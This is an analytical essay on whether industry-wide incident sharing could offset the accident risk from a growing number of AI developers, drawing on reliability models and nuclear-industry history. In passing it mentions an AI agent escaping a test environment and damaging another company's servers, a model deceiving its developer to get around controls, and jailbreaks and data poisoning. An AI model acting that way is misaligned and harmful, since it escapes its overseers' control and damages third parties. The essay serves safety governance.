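# Can industry-wide incident sharing offset the accident risk from more AI developers?

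## What is the proposal, and why does the number of AI developers matter?

In incident sharing, organizations that could suffer the same failures tell each other what happened in their accidents and close calls and what they learned. Airlines and nuclear operators have done it for decades. Since at least 2020, researchers have urged AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) to do it too, and a few have begun to. Sharing matters more as the number of developers grows, because each new developer is another company where a serious accident could happen.

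Suppose each of n developers has a chance p of causing a serious accident in a given year. Suppose also that the accidents are independent, so that an accident at one developer makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. A single developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident somewhere is what remains:

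1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, that comes to 4.9% for 5 developers and 18.2% for 20. Over ten years at the same p, those figures rise to about 39% and 87%.

About five developers are at the frontier today. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers five of the top ones. Others are not far behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A firm that downloads such a model isn't quite a developer, but it can have some of the same accidents.

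It often helps to count expected accidents instead of the chance of at least one. A developer's accident rate is the number of accidents it is expected to cause in a year, and the total accident rate is the sum over all developers. If each developer's rate is 1%, the total is 0.05 a year for 5 developers and 0.2 for 20. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical paper on how fast to develop AI, gives the conversion between the two measures. A cumulative hazard H, meaning the risk added up over time, corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For H = 0.2 that is 18.1%, almost the same as before. The two measures differ more when risks are large. Quadrupling a hazard of 1.386 raises the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 99.6%, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

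Biosafety researchers have applied the same formula to real data. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) counted four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape. The researchers also ran the calculation with 2.4% a year, a figure derived from a government assessment of one planned facility, and got 91%.

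The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate even where there are decades of records. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, describes a dispute over one such estimate. One team put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. A virologist who used the same data, but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. The 1% used here for AI developers is only an illustration. The comparison between 5 and 20 developers doesn't depend much on it, because as long as p is small and the same for every developer, four times as many developers means about four times the risk.

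### What the simple formula leaves out

The result in the example depends heavily on the chance of an accident being the same for every developer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which examines AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, argues that more actors make at least one failure more likely mainly because actors differ. Most may be careful, but some will be overconfident about their systems, care more about profit than about harm to others, or work beyond the reach of the regulators and courts that restrain the rest. If the 15 newcomers in the example each had a 2% chance of an accident instead of 1%, the chance of at least one accident would be about 30%, not 18.2%.

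Carlsmith also gives a reason for p to fall even without incident sharing. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay up, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. Developers likewise have their own reasons to hold back a product that keeps failing. Carlsmith says how far this goes in AI is an empirical question.

His other caveat is that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated, for instance because the same problem is hard for all of them. In an extreme case, there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw causes an accident at all 20 developers, and otherwise none of them has one. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then only 1%, but the expected number is still 0.2 a year, because the rare bad year brings 20 accidents.

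How much developers can learn from each other's incidents depends on whether they have the same faults and whether those faults trigger at different times. If all 20 developers have a fault that triggers at random moments, the other 19 can take warning from the first incident. If it triggers everywhere at once, there's no time for a warning. If each developer's faults come from its own systems and habits, the others gain little from hearing about them.

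The number of developers can also matter for reasons outside this arithmetic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a pause is harder to coordinate when more actors can do frontier development, and that this difficulty raises the risk of losing control of AI. Sharing lessons from incidents would not obviously help with that.

### The proposed offset, in a weak and a strong version

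The proposal is that p does not have to stay fixed. If every developer learns from every other developer's incidents, a larger industry has more incidents to learn from, and each developer can correct faults before suffering from them itself.

The weak claim that sharing lowers each developer's accident rate is easily confused with the strong claim that it lowers the rate enough to cancel the growth in the number of developers. Suppose the industry grows from 5 developers to 20 while sharing cuts p, each developer's annual chance of an accident, from 1% to 0.8%. The weak claim is true, because sharing prevents a fifth of the accidents expected from 20 developers. But the chance of at least one accident in a year is 14.8%, about three times the 4.9% with 5 developers and no sharing. To get back to 4.9%, p would have to fall to about 0.25%.

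High-containment laboratories make a useful comparison, because there someone has estimated the effect of a safety measure. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, note that the risk from any one facility in any one year is probably low but adds up over many facilities and years. In 2023 there were 51 laboratories operating at the highest biosafety level, with 3 under construction and 15 planned. If all of those open, the number will have grown by 35%. In the team's simulations, testing workers once a week cut the chance that an infected worker sets off an outbreak of 50 or more cases from 42% to 30%, under pessimistic assumptions about the tests. If the new laboratories are like the old ones, that would just about cancel the growth. (This is screening, not incident sharing, and the 29% reduction comes from a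 model. The point is only that the strong claim needs a number on both sides.)

People usually make the weak claim about AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, observes that other industries share information about near misses to make new accidents less likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes incident reporting as a way to find weaknesses in existing controls and inform corrections that reduce future risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance on its agenda for the field, on the grounds that developers now learn many lessons in isolation. These claims are plausible, but none includes an estimate of how much sharing would reduce risk.

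### Accidents, near misses and who hears about them

Suppose several restaurants bought the same deep fryer, which has a thermostat that sometimes sticks. In one kitchen the oil catches fire and badly burns a cook. That is an accident, an unintended event that causes serious harm. An AI developer can have an accident while developing a system or while running one. In another kitchen the oil starts to smoke, and someone switches the fryer off in time. That is a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but was stopped or happened to do no serious harm. "Incident" covers both accidents and near misses.

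A precursor is an earlier, less harmful incident with the same cause as a later accident. The smoking oil was a precursor if the same fault, a stuck thermostat, later starts a fire in that kitchen or the one next door. Nobody can know this when the oil smokes, which is a good reason to investigate near misses before anyone gets hurt.

Incident sharing is like the owner of the smoking fryer telling the other restaurants on the street to check their thermostats. Incident reporting, which means notifying a designated body, is like the owner telling the fire department instead. The other kitchens then hear about the thermostat only if the fire department tells them.

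The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes much the same distinction between sharing and reporting. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes sharing as continuous and running in many directions, and reporting as one-way, to an authority, after a qualifying event. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks separately whether a country has a reporting channel, whether the channel covers near misses, and whether formal arrangements exist for passing the information on. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, points out that the European Union's reporting regime does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

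Reporting and sharing can also conflict. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and finds that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. For example, a restaurant owner who expects a fine may not report the smoking oil.

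Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that many official definitions don't. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. This is a serious gap if incident sharing is to offset accident risk, because developers can learn from near misses before an accident happens.

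### Why deliberate misuse is a separate problem

If someone deliberately attacks one AI developer's system, checking for the kinds of faults that cause accidents won't protect the other developers. They might still want to know how the attacker got in, but that is a different lesson because an attacker, unlike a technical fault, can change tactics once defenses improve.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The distinction between accidents and misalignment matters less here. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and damages another company's servers, this is an accident from the developers' perspective, even if the agent acted knowingly. Nobody at the company that built the agent intended the damage, and other developers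 can check their own agents for the same fault.

The distinction between accidents and misuse matters because some existing arrangements mostly cover misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Most of the examples the Forum gives involve attackers, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data poisoning and attempts to gain unauthorized access, though it also lists "model autonomy" as one capability of concern. An exchange like this could work very well and still do little about accidents.

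### Why nuclear power and aviation are the usual models

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, January 2025) makes the fullest argument from aviation and nuclear power to AI. It starts from the premise that AI safety was coming to rely on voluntary, industry-led initiatives, and that two consortia had recently formed, the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. It argues that consortia were key to improving safety in both industries, and that voluntary initiatives could do something similar for AI by drawing on AI companies' expertise and resources without burdening them excessively. It takes four lessons from each industry and turns them into five recommendations for consortia and two for national regulators.

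Their evidence includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. This evidence can show what consortia did and whether safety improved at the same time, but it is much harder to separate the consortia's contribution from that of better equipment or stricter regulators. They also study more than incident sharing, so even a clear success for voluntary initiatives would leave open how much the shared lessons contributed.

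*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) had already urged AI developers to share incidents, and it named nuclear power and cybersecurity as fields where the practice was more mature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers are studying nuclear and aviation incident systems to design similar ones for AI.

One reason for choosing nuclear power and aviation is how bad their worst accidents can be. Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a 1975 estimate of up to 3,000 deaths soon after a worst-case reactor accident, and the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Ortega expects future AI systems to pose threats on a comparable scale. Another reason is that learning mainly from disasters would be too dangerous in either industry.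 The National Academies' *Lessons from Other Industries* (2022) describes both as relying on highly complex systems that are safe only when they work exactly as they should, and notes that tests and theoretical models never fully represent the real world. Both industries therefore also have to learn from operating experience.

In the nuclear model, plant operators share reports of their incidents through industry bodies, which also send experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. In the aviation model, as a pilot explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, aviation workers confidentially report their own mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Workers who file promptly also get limited immunity for inadvertent violations.

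It is uncertain how well either carries over to AI, most obviously because AI changes faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* notes that nuclear plant technology changes slowly, while a new AI model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which takes aviation's exchange of safety information as one of its models, calls the analogy imperfect for a similar reason, and adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. A warning about a faulty pump stays useful for as long as plants run that pump, which may be decades, but one about an AI model may be out of date before another developer acts on it, unless the fault lies in something that outlasts the model, such as how developers train or test their systems.

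## How far would sharing have to cut each developer's accident rate?

The total accident rate is n × p, where n is the number of developers and p is each developer's accident rate. To keep the total level, p has to fall in inverse proportion to n, so when the industry grew from 5 developers to 20, p had to fall to about a quarter of its old value.

If only a few developers are added, each developer's accident rate, p, has to fall only slightly. When a sixth developer joins five others, p has to fall by a sixth, from 1% to 0.83%. With 10 developers it has to fall by half, and with 50 by nine tenths. The cut must be larger if newcomers are less careful. In the earlier example, where the 15 newcomers each have a rate of 2%, the average rate would have to fall by 86%.

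Whether sharing could achieve such cuts depends on how developers learn, and two simple models give very different answers. In one, accident rates fall smoothly as developers gain experience. In the other, developers work through a list of faults, correcting each one after it causes an accident. The numbers in both models are illustrations, not estimates of the risk from AI.

### Learning as a smooth curve

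Suppose each developer's accident rate is

a·E^(−b)

Here E is the experience the developer can draw on, in years, and a is the accident rate of a developer with one year of experience. The learning exponent b sets how fast the rate falls as experience grows. If b is 0, experience doesn't lower the rate. Each doubling of experience cuts the rate by 19% if b is 0.3, and by half if b is 1.

Sharing adds other developers' experience to a developer's own:

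E = t(1 + s(n − 1))

Here t is the number of years each developer has operated, n is the number of developers, and s is the share of the others' experience that reaches each one. E equals t when s = 0, because a developer learns only from its own experience, and rises to nt when s = 1, because it learns as much from an incident elsewhere as from one of its own.

If b = 0.3 and the industry grows from 5 developers to 20, each developer's rate must fall by 75% to keep the total constant. Without sharing, the rates don't change and the total quadruples. With s = 0.2, E rises from 1.8t to 4.8t, which cuts each rate by about a quarter and multiplies the total by 2.98. With full sharing, E quadruples and the total is multiplied by 2.64, because each rate falls by 34%, less than half the cut needed.

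Under full sharing the total accident rate works out as

n·a·(nt)^(−b) = a·t^(−b)·n^(1−b)

Total accident risk grows with the number of developers, n, unless b is at least 1, because each new developer adds a full developer's worth of risk, while the experience it contributes has diminishing returns. If sharing passes on only a fifth of other developers' experience, b would have to be about 1.4 to stop that growth.

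These figures assume that the first five developers were already sharing. If they had not been, and full sharing began only as the industry grew to 20, the total would be multiplied by just 1.63, and a b of 0.46 would be enough to break even. But the lower multiplier includes a gain that the five developers could have had by sharing among themselves. That gain can happen only once, so going from 20 developers to 80 would multiply the total by 2.64 again.

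The formula also gives every developer the same t, which is wrong for newcomers. Suppose five established developers have ten years' experience each and 15 newcomers have one year each. If nobody shares, a newcomer's accident rate is twice that of an established developer, and the total accident rate is 7 times what it was with only the five. If all 20 share everything, the newcomers start with the established developers' lessons, and the total is 3.7 times that of five developers who shared. Sharing helps more when newcomers are inexperienced, but more of the increase also remains after sharing, because the newcomers add few lessons of their own.

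### The exponents engineers have measured

The curve comes from reliability engineering. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that several different mechanical and electromechanical systems improved at very similar rates during development. He divided the failures so far by the test time so far and plotted the result against test time, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell roughly on a straight line, and the steepness of that line is the exponent b. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later turned the pattern into a statistical model, which lets engineers calculate margins of error for b. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies Crow's model to self-driving cars.

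*Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example of this measurement. A machine failed eight times in 1,500 hours of operation, and engineers worked on it as failures occurred. The average time between failures rose from 33 hours at the first failure to 187 hours by the eighth, which gives an exponent of about 0.44.

By NIST's rule of thumb, virtually all such tests give exponents between 0.3 and 0.6. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) reports historical values for American weapons, and the Safety and Reliability Society's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* gives a typical range for British planners. The last column below shows the results of putting these exponents into the formula for full sharing.

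| Source | Systems | Exponent b | Total accident rate when 5 developers become 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Weapons measured by hours or distance | 0.34 on average (0.23 to 0.53) | × 2.5 (1.9 to 2.9) |
| Department of Defense | Missiles and other one-shot systems | 0.47 at the median (0.27 to 0.64) | × 2.1 (1.6 to 2.8) |
| NIST | Reliability tests in many industries | 0.3 to 0.6 | × 1.7 to 2.6 |
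| SARS | Defence equipment | 0.1 to 0.6 | × 1.7 to 3.5 |

None of these ranges comes close to 1, but they suggest that b depends partly on effort. SARS gives an expected b of 0.1 when reliability gets little attention during development, and 0.6 when there is a vigorous test programme with fast corrections and active management support.

AI developers could easily do worse than these figures. The exponents come from tests in which one team repeatedly ran a single design until it failed and then fixed it. The closest thing in this literature to incident sharing is in SARS, which allows engineers to add together the hours and failures of several machines on test, but only if the machines are built to the same standard, and AI developers' systems aren't. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review for the US military, adds that improvement is specific to the conditions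 of use. A system that engineers have debugged in the cold may fail more often when they first test it in the heat. Both points are reasons to expect an s well below 1.

Improvement may also stop at some point, although the curve implies that it continues indefinitely. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones examined 14 sets of failure data from military handbooks and a journal article. Four showed no improvement. The other ten improved early on, and most of them then settled at a roughly constant failure rate. Their final rates averaged 17% of the initial ones. If AI developers' accident rates level off in this way, sharing will help them reach that level sooner, but 20 developers at that level will still have four times as many accidents as five.

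### Learning as a list of faults

The second model is much more favorable to incident sharing. In this model, every developer starts with the same K faults. Each fault causes accidents at a rate of λ (lambda) a year at each developer until that developer corrects it. A developer that has an accident immediately corrects the fault that caused it.

Without sharing, the chance that a particular fault has caused an accident at a particular developer by year T is 1 − e^(−λT). There are K faults at each of n developers, so the expected number of accidents is

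nK(1 − e^(−λT))

With perfect sharing, the first accident at any developer leads all of them to correct the fault. The fault is now n times as likely to cause an accident in any given week, because n developers are exposed to it, but it can do so only once. The expected number is

K(1 − e^(−nλT))

This never exceeds K, however many developers there are.

Some faults will be developer-specific, and sharing does nothing to prevent those. If half of the K faults are common and half are developer-specific, the first formula applies to one half and the second to the other. The table shows the results for K = 10, λ = 0.05 and T = 10 years.

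| Expected accidents in ten years | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 19.7 | 78.7 |
| Perfect sharing, all faults common | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Perfect sharing, half the faults developer-specific | 14.4 | 44.3 |

When all faults are common to every developer, the strong claim is almost entirely true. Twenty developers that share incidents have about half as many accidents as five that don't, and hardly more than five that do. When half the faults are developer-specific, most of this benefit disappears. Sharing still prevents 44% of the accidents that 20 developers would otherwise have, but they have three times as many accidents as five developers that also share.

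I chose a high λ here to make the mechanism visible.

With ten faults, it gives each developer half an accident a year at the start, 50 times the 1% a year used earlier. At λ = 0.001, which matches the 1%, 20 developers can expect 1.99 accidents between them in ten years without sharing and 1.81 with it. Sharing prevents so few because most of the faults never cause an accident at any developer in those ten years, so there is nothing to learn from. When accidents are this rare, sharing can prevent a large share of them only if near misses reveal the same faults far more often than accidents do.

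### Why the two models disagree

For a single developer, the list of faults is one of the oldest models of software reliability. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 version, which assumes that there is a fixed number of faults, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that corrections work instantly and introduce no new faults. With perfect sharing among n developers, the process is the same but runs n times as fast.

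Real faults differ in how likely they are to cause failures, which weakens the case for sharing somewhat. In an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs, *Software reliability* found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely enough to invalidate many popular models. Suppose five of the ten faults have a λ of 0.095 and the other five a λ of 0.005, keeping the average at 0.05. With perfect sharing, five developers then have 6.1 accidents in ten years and 20 have 8.2, an increase of 35%, compared with 9% when all faults have the same λ. The increase is larger because 20 developers run into rare faults that five would mostly not have met yet.

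*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives an upper bound on the failure rate that doesn't require knowing λ, the number of failures per year that a given fault causes. Engineers probably find and remove a fault with a high λ early, while one with a low λ survives but causes few failures. A fault survives to time T with probability e^(−λT), so the expected number of failures per year from it at that point is λe^(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. For K faults, the expected failure rate at time T is therefore at most K/(eT).

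Bishop and Bloomfield consider a single program, but their argument extends easily to an industry. Without sharing, each developer's accident rate is at most K/(eT), and the total is at most n times that. With perfect sharing, each developer benefits from nT years of experience, so its own limit falls to K/(enT). Multiplying by n developers gives K/(eT) again. With ten common faults and ten years of operation, the limit for the whole industry is 0.37 accidents a year, whether it has 5 developers or 20. (It is a worst case. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield get a less pessimistic limit by assuming a particular spread of failure rates.)

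So unequal faults alone don't refute the strong claim, as long as the list of faults is finite, but the smooth curve describes a list that is effectively endless. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) models a learner that meets K situations at random. If all the situations are equally common, the part the learner has not mastered shrinks exponentially, as in the fault model. If the situations become rarer following a power law, that part shrinks along a power-law curve with an exponent of β/(1 + β), where β is a positive number that describes how quickly they become rarer, so the exponent is always below 1. If AI faults have a similar long tail of rare ones, we should expect a learning exponent below 1, and sharing won't fully offset growth.

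### Repeats before the correction arrives

The fault model also assumes that everyone corrects a fault the moment it first causes an accident. In practice there is a correction delay. If it lasts d years, the other n − 1 developers go on running systems with the fault for that long, each at a rate of λ. This adds about

(n − 1)λd

accidents per common fault, provided λd is small. With 20 developers, λ = 0.05 and a delay of one year, that is 0.95 repeats per fault, or 9.5 for all ten faults. Added to the ten first accidents, they bring the total to 19.5, almost exactly what five developers have with no sharing at all. A delay of one month adds only 0.8.

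The same delay causes more accidents in a larger industry. With five developers, a year's delay adds fewer than two accidents. If the industry grew from 5 to 20 developers, they would have to cut the delay to about a fifth of its original length to keep the number of repeat accidents per fault the same.

Long delays can happen even when a correction already exists. Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, studied failures of an operating system that many customers ran on computers built to keep working when parts failed. They could trace 153 failures from a period of about four months in 1991 to software faults, and 110 of those failures (72%) were repeats of faults that someone had already reported.

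Lee and Iyer give four reasons. Designing and testing a correction took time. Installing it sometimes meant shutting the system down, so customers put it off. Some corrections didn't work. Probably most important, customers who had not suffered from a fault often hesitated to install the correction because they feared it would cause new problems. These problems arose even though one manufacturer was supplying corrections for its own product. AI developers would each have to work out how a competitor's lesson applied to their own systems, which gives them more reasons to wait.

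### Imperfect corrections and new faults

A correction may also reduce a fault's accident rate without eliminating it. The Department of Defense found that corrections in past weapons programmes cut a fault's failure rate by about 70% on average, with a range of 55% to 85%, though it notes that software corrections may be more effective. If every AI developer corrected every fault at once and each correction cut a fault's accident rate by 70%, 20 developers together would still have 1.2 times the combined accident rate that five had at the start.

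The handbook's formula for the best reliability a programme can reach also accounts for faults that nobody tries to correct, perhaps because correcting them would cost too much. If corrections address a fraction M of the original failure rate and remove a fraction f of what they address, the rate can fall no lower than 1 − Mf of its starting value. With M = 0.95 and f = 0.70, the limit is 33.5%. Reaching it would offset a tripling of the industry, from 5 developers to about 15, but not a quadrupling. Further rounds of correction could lower the rate more, but each round would need more incidents to learn from.

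New faults are a more serious problem for the strong claim. According to the National Research Council, the process normally includes checking that a correction has not introduced new failure modes. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes an infinite number of faults, because programmers correct faults imperfectly and keep updating their software.

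Suppose each of n developers introduces r new faults a year, and every fault spreads to the whole industry, say because other developers copy the method that contains it. Under perfect sharing, each fault causes one accident before everyone corrects it, so the long-run total is nr accidents a year. With r = 0.1, that is 0.5 a year for 5 developers and 2 for 20. Without sharing, each fault would eventually cause an accident at every developer, for a total of n²r, or 2.5 a year with 5 developers and 40 with 20. Sharing prevents 95% of the accidents among 20 developers, but even with sharing, accidents quadruple when the industry grows from 5 developers to 20.

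The result would be different if new faults came mainly from advances that the whole industry adopts together, such as a new training method. If these advances introduce a fixed number of faults a year, however many developers there are, perfect sharing keeps the total accident rate at that number. The result therefore depends heavily on whether additional developers mostly introduce their own faults or mostly run into the same ones as everyone else.

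### What the evidence has to supply

Judging whether incident sharing could offset the accident risk from more AI developers requires four quantities. The Department of Defense gives managers a similar list for a single weapon, including the share of the failure rate that corrections address and how long the corrections take.

The proportion of faults that developers have in common limits how much sharing can achieve. In the ten-year example, about 86% of faults would have to be common for 20 developers with otherwise perfect sharing to match the accident risk of five developers with no sharing.

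The share of lessons that gets through matters as much as the share of faults that are common, because the two multiply. Suppose 80% of faults are common, and the lessons from 80% of those reach every developer in a usable form, while the rest reach nobody. Sharing then deals with only 64% of faults, and 20 developers have about 35 accidents in ten years.

The correction delay lasts until the last exposed developer has made the change, so the warning date alone is not enough to measure it. A six-month delay would raise those 35 accidents to about 38. That is less than half the 79 that 20 developers would have without sharing, but nearly twice the 20 that five developers would have.

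The rate of new faults matters more over longer periods, because the original list of faults eventually runs out while new ones keep appearing. This rate has to be measured both per developer and across the industry, because if the industry-wide rate rises in proportion to the number of developers, the total accident rate would grow even with perfect sharing.

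## How do nuclear operators share lessons, and did this make them safer?

Nuclear operators began to share lessons from incidents systematically after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, two accidents that better sharing might have prevented. Both had precursors at other plants, and some engineers had understood the danger well before each accident. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and operators worldwide set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. American reactors have since improved a great deal by almost every measure, but sharing is only one of several possible reasons.

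### What engineers knew before Three Mile Island

Most American reactors keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve opens at the top of a tank called the pressurizer. In September 1977, this valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Pressure fell as water escaped, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

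On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. This time the leak lasted more than two hours. The operators made the same mistake, cutting the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor core lost its water and was badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, concluded that the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open if the operators had left the pumps alone.

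Several people had warned of this danger. *A Little Background*, Devanney's highly critical account, names two of them, both at Babcock & Wilcox. Joe Kelly, an engineer, suggested in a memo of November 1, 1977 that the company tell its customers about Davis-Besse. The department in charge of operator training dismissed the suggestion, and one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing. Bert Dunn, the head of emergency core cooling, sent a much stronger memo in February 1978. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, had pointed out the same danger in January. In April an engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis and waited nine months for a reply. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC warned the plants.

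A warning might not have helped much even if Three Mile Island had received one. Reports from other plants went first to analysts with no nuclear background, who sometimes took months to pass them on. The training department then often took several more months to read them, and it held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

The company had not learned very well from its own experience either. The plant's relief valve had already stuck open a year before the accident, and the company had responded by installing an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. During the accident the operators saw the light and believed the valve was shut.

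These valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. That is encouraging for incident sharing in one respect, because sharing can prevent rare accidents only if the same faults show up much more often in near misses.

### What engineers knew before Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a large Soviet design in use at several plants. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), revised their earlier account of the accident and included a Soviet commission's findings. The report describes two warnings that came before the accident.

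The first RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, had an accident on November 30, 1975 that released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A government commission realized that the reactor's design was to blame, and in 1976 it called for research into whether the emergency shutdown system was fast enough. But nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real cause.

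The plants did receive a new rule after Leningrad. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it required operators to shut the reactor down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They didn't know that with too few rods inserted, an emergency shutdown could make things worse.

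Engineers discovered that danger in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The rods had graphite tips, and when operators inserted them from their highest position, the tips pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction there briefly sped up. Tests at Chernobyl's Unit 4 showed the same effect. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design, but he never did. He also planned to limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but according to the IAEA's advisers, the matter was apparently forgotten.

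On April 26, 1986, during a test at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods. A later calculation put the margin at the equivalent of eight rods, about half the minimum. The operators pressed the emergency stop button, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisers could not establish for certain what started the surge, but they thought the rods had probably contributed decisively. Less than a month and a half after the accident, Soviet officials announced the main corrections for the remaining RBMKs, several of which engineers had proposed years earlier.

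Operators didn't learn from Leningrad because what happened there was concealed. After Ignalina, the designer did send out the warning, but nobody made sure that anyone acted on it.

### How INPO handles an event

INPO is a non-profit company that the American nuclear industry funds and oversees. Its members are all 22 organizations licensed to build or run commercial nuclear plants in the United States. It has a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, including people on loan from the plants. INPO's January 2025 account of its procedures appears in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

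Suppose a backup generator fails to start during a test because of a faulty switch. Nobody gets hurt, and the plant has other generators, so this is a near miss. The plant has to report it to INPO. Plants must file a preliminary report on the most urgent events within six business days of discovering them. The deadline is about a month for less urgent events and 90 days for routine ones. Other members can see the report in a shared database, so a plant that uses the same switch can check its own without waiting for INPO's analysis.

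INPO's staff then screen the report for how serious the event was and whether it could happen elsewhere. They also look for patterns, because several failures of the same kind of switch are probably not a coincidence. AI now helps by tagging each event with keywords, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive.

If the lesson applies widely, INPO may send its members an event report at one of four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in Level 1 and 2 reports. In a Level 1 report, for example, INPO might tell every plant to test its switches and replace any of the faulty type. Level 3 and 4 reports only describe events or trends, and members decide what to do about them.

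About every two years, a team from INPO visits each plant and checks, among other things, whether the plant's response to the mandatory recommendations has worked. Every second visit is a full peer review, which has typically involved 18 to 25 experts. They watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to fire protection. A smaller team makes the other visits. If either team found the faulty switch still in place, it would tell the utility's chief executive.

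That check was missing after Ignalina. It also limits how long a failed correction is likely to go unnoticed. Two years is still a long time, because in the earlier example a one-year delay nearly doubled the number of accidents among 20 developers.

INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5. It sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, so a bad one can raise a plant's premiums. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the member's chief executive, then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the membership.

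Nearly all of this is confidential. Members may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders, and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. Even other members don't see the details of a plant's evaluation. The NRC gets some of the data and can send observers to some inspections if the plant agrees. If INPO discovers a violation of federal rules, it makes sure the NRC hears about it. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they know the information will stay private. This is plausible, but the confidentiality also means outsiders have to judge INPO largely by the figures it and the industry choose to publish.

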